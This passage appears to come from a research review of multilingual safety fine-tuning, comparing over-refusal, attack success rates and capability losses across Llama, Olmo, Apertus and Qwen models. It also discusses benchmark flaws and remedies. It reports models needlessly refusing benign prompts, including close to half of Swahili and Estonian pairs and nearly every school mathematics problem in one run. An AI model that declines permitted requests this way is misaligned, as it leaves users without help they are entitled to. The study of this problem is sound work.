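SFT made Llama much safer but raised its over-refusal rate outside English from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO brought the rate down to 5.3% with almost no loss of safety. In English, over-refusal hardly changed at any stage, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem.

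Olmo's over-refusal outside English rose tenfold after SFT, and DPO removed only about a third of the increase. After both stages, the model declined 45.1% of benign pairs in Swahili and 43.6% in Estonian, up from less than 1% in each before training. At that point Olmo also gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the harmful requests, so its low refusal rates do not show that it could tell harmful requests from benign ones. It seems to have learned to refuse in these languages without learning which requests to refuse. This may be because it separates harmful requests from benign look-alikes poorly, as the models Balani and Panda studied did in languages such as Swahili and Amharic.

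Both Apertus models ended with less over-refusal than they started with, but they also had more to lose, especially in English.

Over-refusal can increase even in languages with no safety data. In the published per-language figures, Llama's over-refusal after both stages averaged just under 5% in the 43 trained languages besides English, about where it began. In the 16 untrained languages, the average rose from 4.0% to 6.8%, with increases of more than ten points in Irish, Welsh and Urdu. Some languages had fewer than 30 scored answers, so their individual figures are rough.

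Math scores fell in all four models, with Llama losing 15.5 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of the general instructions may be the cause, and their experiments on base models partly support this. When they left the general instructions out, SFT on the safety data barely changed GSM8K accuracy for Llama (56.0% to 56.3%) or Apertus-v1.5 (67.6% to 66.8%), and Olmo improved from 75.4% to 80.8%. With the general instructions included, Apertus-v1.5 fell to 58.0%. But Apertus-8B lost about five points either way.

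### Over-refusal and the amount of safety data

Egida's training pairs contain no harmless questions, so training on them shows the effect of adding more refusals. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a public set of about 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are meant to be harmless, and on its harder subset of about 1,000.

Three of the four models stayed fairly stable on the main training sets. Llama-3.1-70B was also stable up to about 2,000 training pairs, but near 4,000 it refused more than 20% of the prompts in both sets. The pairs beyond the first 2,000 added many needless refusals and little extra protection.

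The team then trained two models on 10,000 to 100,000 pairs, adding questions from three other sources. With 50,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B declined up to 35% of the full set and 70% of the hard subset. Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable even with 100,000 pairs, so no single amount of data is safe for every model.

The two Llama models are hard to compare because the team used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times higher for the large models than for the small ones. This may explain why the 70B model began over-refusing so much sooner, but it can't explain why Qwen-2.5-72B, trained with the same settings, did not. Qwen's protection, however, was weaker than even the small Llama's.

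### Knowledge scores and free writing

A model can keep its score on a multiple-choice test, where it only has to pick A, B, C or D, while its ordinary answers turn into refusals or clumsy prose. After training on Egida, Llama-3.1-70B kept its results on a collection of tests with fixed answers, but its ROUGE score on an open-ended version of MMLU dropped sharply. ROUGE counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, so a change of style can lower it even when the content is right. But refusals also rose, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues consider this a possible cause of the drop.

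In the RefusEU experiments, safety training barely changed scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test. Krasnodębska and colleagues used this test, which covers nine of their 12 languages as well as Chinese and Korean. The 8B model averaged 52.4% before training and between 52.0% and 52.4% after it, depending on the data mixture. The 70B model went from 73.0% to between 72.7% and 72.9%. No language lost more than about 0.7 points in any run.

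They also gave the models 50 short writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or making a polite request. GPT-OSS-120B scored each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness (whether it did what the task required). The table shows the correctness scores.

| Model and languages | Before | English only | Six high-resource | All except English | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, high-resource | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.32 | 3.52 | 3.64 |
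| 8B, low-resource | 2.05 | 1.14 | 1.59 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| 70B, high-resource | 4.53 | 4.72 | 3.95 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| 70B, low-resource | 4.15 | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.71 | 3.31 |

English-only training lowered the 8B model's score here to near the minimum in low-resource languages, although it looked as good as any other training when judged by attack success rate (ASR). Some of these answers may have been in the wrong language, which was already a frequent fault of the model.

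Training on all 12 languages made the larger model safest but also reduced its correctness in low-resource languages the most. Its score fell from 4.04 to 2.58 in Latvian and from 4.04 to 2.76 in Lithuanian. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the larger model's losses as minor. The 8B model's scores fell by fewer points after training on the same data, partly because they started lower.

The fluency results are less clear. The paper reports a larger drop in low-resource languages for the 8B model. But in its table, average fluency in those languages rises from 2.04 to about 2.46 with three of the mixtures and falls, to 1.09, only when English was left out. The starting scores for fluency and correctness are identical in all six low-resource languages, so the paper probably printed one column twice. Some scores after training also match across the two measures, including several that contribute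 to the apparent gains in high-resource languages after English-only training.

### Flaws in the tests of over-refusal

A test of over-refusal is only as good as its claim that the prompts are harmless. When Neuwinger and colleagues had their judge model examine prompts from OR-Bench, it considered about 20% of them harmful. If that is right, a perfect model would decline about 20% of the prompts, and the overall refusal rate is

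$$
R = 0.2\,r_h + 0.8\,r_b
$$

where $r_h$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines and $r_b$ the share of harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 24.8% after SFT and DPO on MSafeTemp. Before training, $r_b$ was at most about 6%. Afterwards it was somewhere between 6%, if the model declined every harmful prompt, and 31%, if it declined none. The increase could therefore consist almost entirely of justified refusals or almost entirely of needless ones. The judge is also a strict one, and a more lenient judge would probably find fewer harmful prompts.

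Different over-refusal tests can give very different results for the same model. Before training on MSafeTemp, Apertus-8B refused 82.6% of OR-Bench prompts but only 8.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 0.3% of harmless cybersecurity requests. DPO lowered Olmo's over-refusal on benign pairs from 28.4% to 19.8% but raised its refusals on OR-Bench from 26.4% to 49.8%. Benign pairs also have label problems, since human raters agreed with only 65% of MSafeTemp's benign labels.

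Measured over-refusal also depends on how refusals are counted. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "I apologize", and they warn that a model that often starts with an apology may look worse than it is. Their list also includes "harm reduction", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about drugs. Using a judge model avoids this problem, but researchers must still choose whether to count partial answers as refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal from SFT disappeared, because the models had mostly hedged or answered in part.

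A model can also give a useless answer without refusing. The test set *TukaBench* (2026) includes benign prompts in English and six African languages. The tested models often declined close to half of these prompts, and they gave more off-target or incoherent answers in the African languages than in English. MSafeTemp counts only refusals on safety grounds, so Llama's 0% over-refusal rate in Zulu does not show that its Zulu answers were useful.

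### Comparing the remedies

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) divides existing remedies for needless refusals into two kinds. Some use training to change which prompts the model refuses, for example by adding a stage before safety training that contrasts harmful and harmless prompts. Others intervene in particular parts of the model, such as the activations in layers that matter for safety. The paper adds that researchers still poorly understand why training on correctly labelled data causes needless refusals.

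Changing the training data is the most direct option for someone building a dataset. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless examples for the uncensored Llama. One had about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca collection, and the other had only 248 examples made from the harmless parts of the harmful training requests.

| Harmless training data | School mathematics (declined, %) | OR-Bench, hard subset (declined, %) | Harmful requests in SorryBench (ASR, %) |
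|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| 248 matched examples | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 |

With the general data, the model refused nearly every mathematics problem. The matched examples prevented this but modestly reduced safety, although refusals on the hard subset were still far above their starting level. The team counted refusals by keyword and tested only in English.

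General instructions helped more in MSafeTemp, where they were added to benign questions instead of replacing them. In Neuwinger and colleagues' comparison of base models, Apertus-8B refused 7.7% of benign non-English pairs after SFT and DPO with the general data and 12.2% without it. For Apertus-v1.5, the figures were 9.9% and 13.2%. The general data raised ASR by only 0.7 points in both models. It also raised Apertus-8B's score on a standard instruction-following test from 39.2% to 66.9%.

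The general data made the biggest difference on harmless cybersecurity requests. After SFT without the general data, Apertus-8B declined 38.7% of these requests and Apertus-v1.5 declined 66.6%, despite the many benign questions in the safety data. With the general data, both declined about 5%. Benign pairs evidently teach a model little about harmless requests in fields they don't cover.

DPO on the model's own answers lowered over-refusal outside English by seven to nine points in all four instruction-tuned models. It also brought refusals of the cybersecurity requests below 5% in the two base models trained without general data. But using the model's own answers is not enough, since Llama-3.1-70B became much more likely to refuse after training on Egida, whose rejected answers also came from the target models. The content of the pairs probably matters more, because most of MSafeTemp's pairs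 reward helping with a harmless question and none of Egida's do. Training on MSafeTemp's harmful pairs alone would show how much of the improvement comes from the harmless ones.

Lost writing ability may need a different remedy. Krasnodębska and colleagues got more fluent and correct answers from the 8B models in low-resource languages by translating the task into English, then translating the model's answer back. This helped even Meta's original 8B model but did little for the 70B models.
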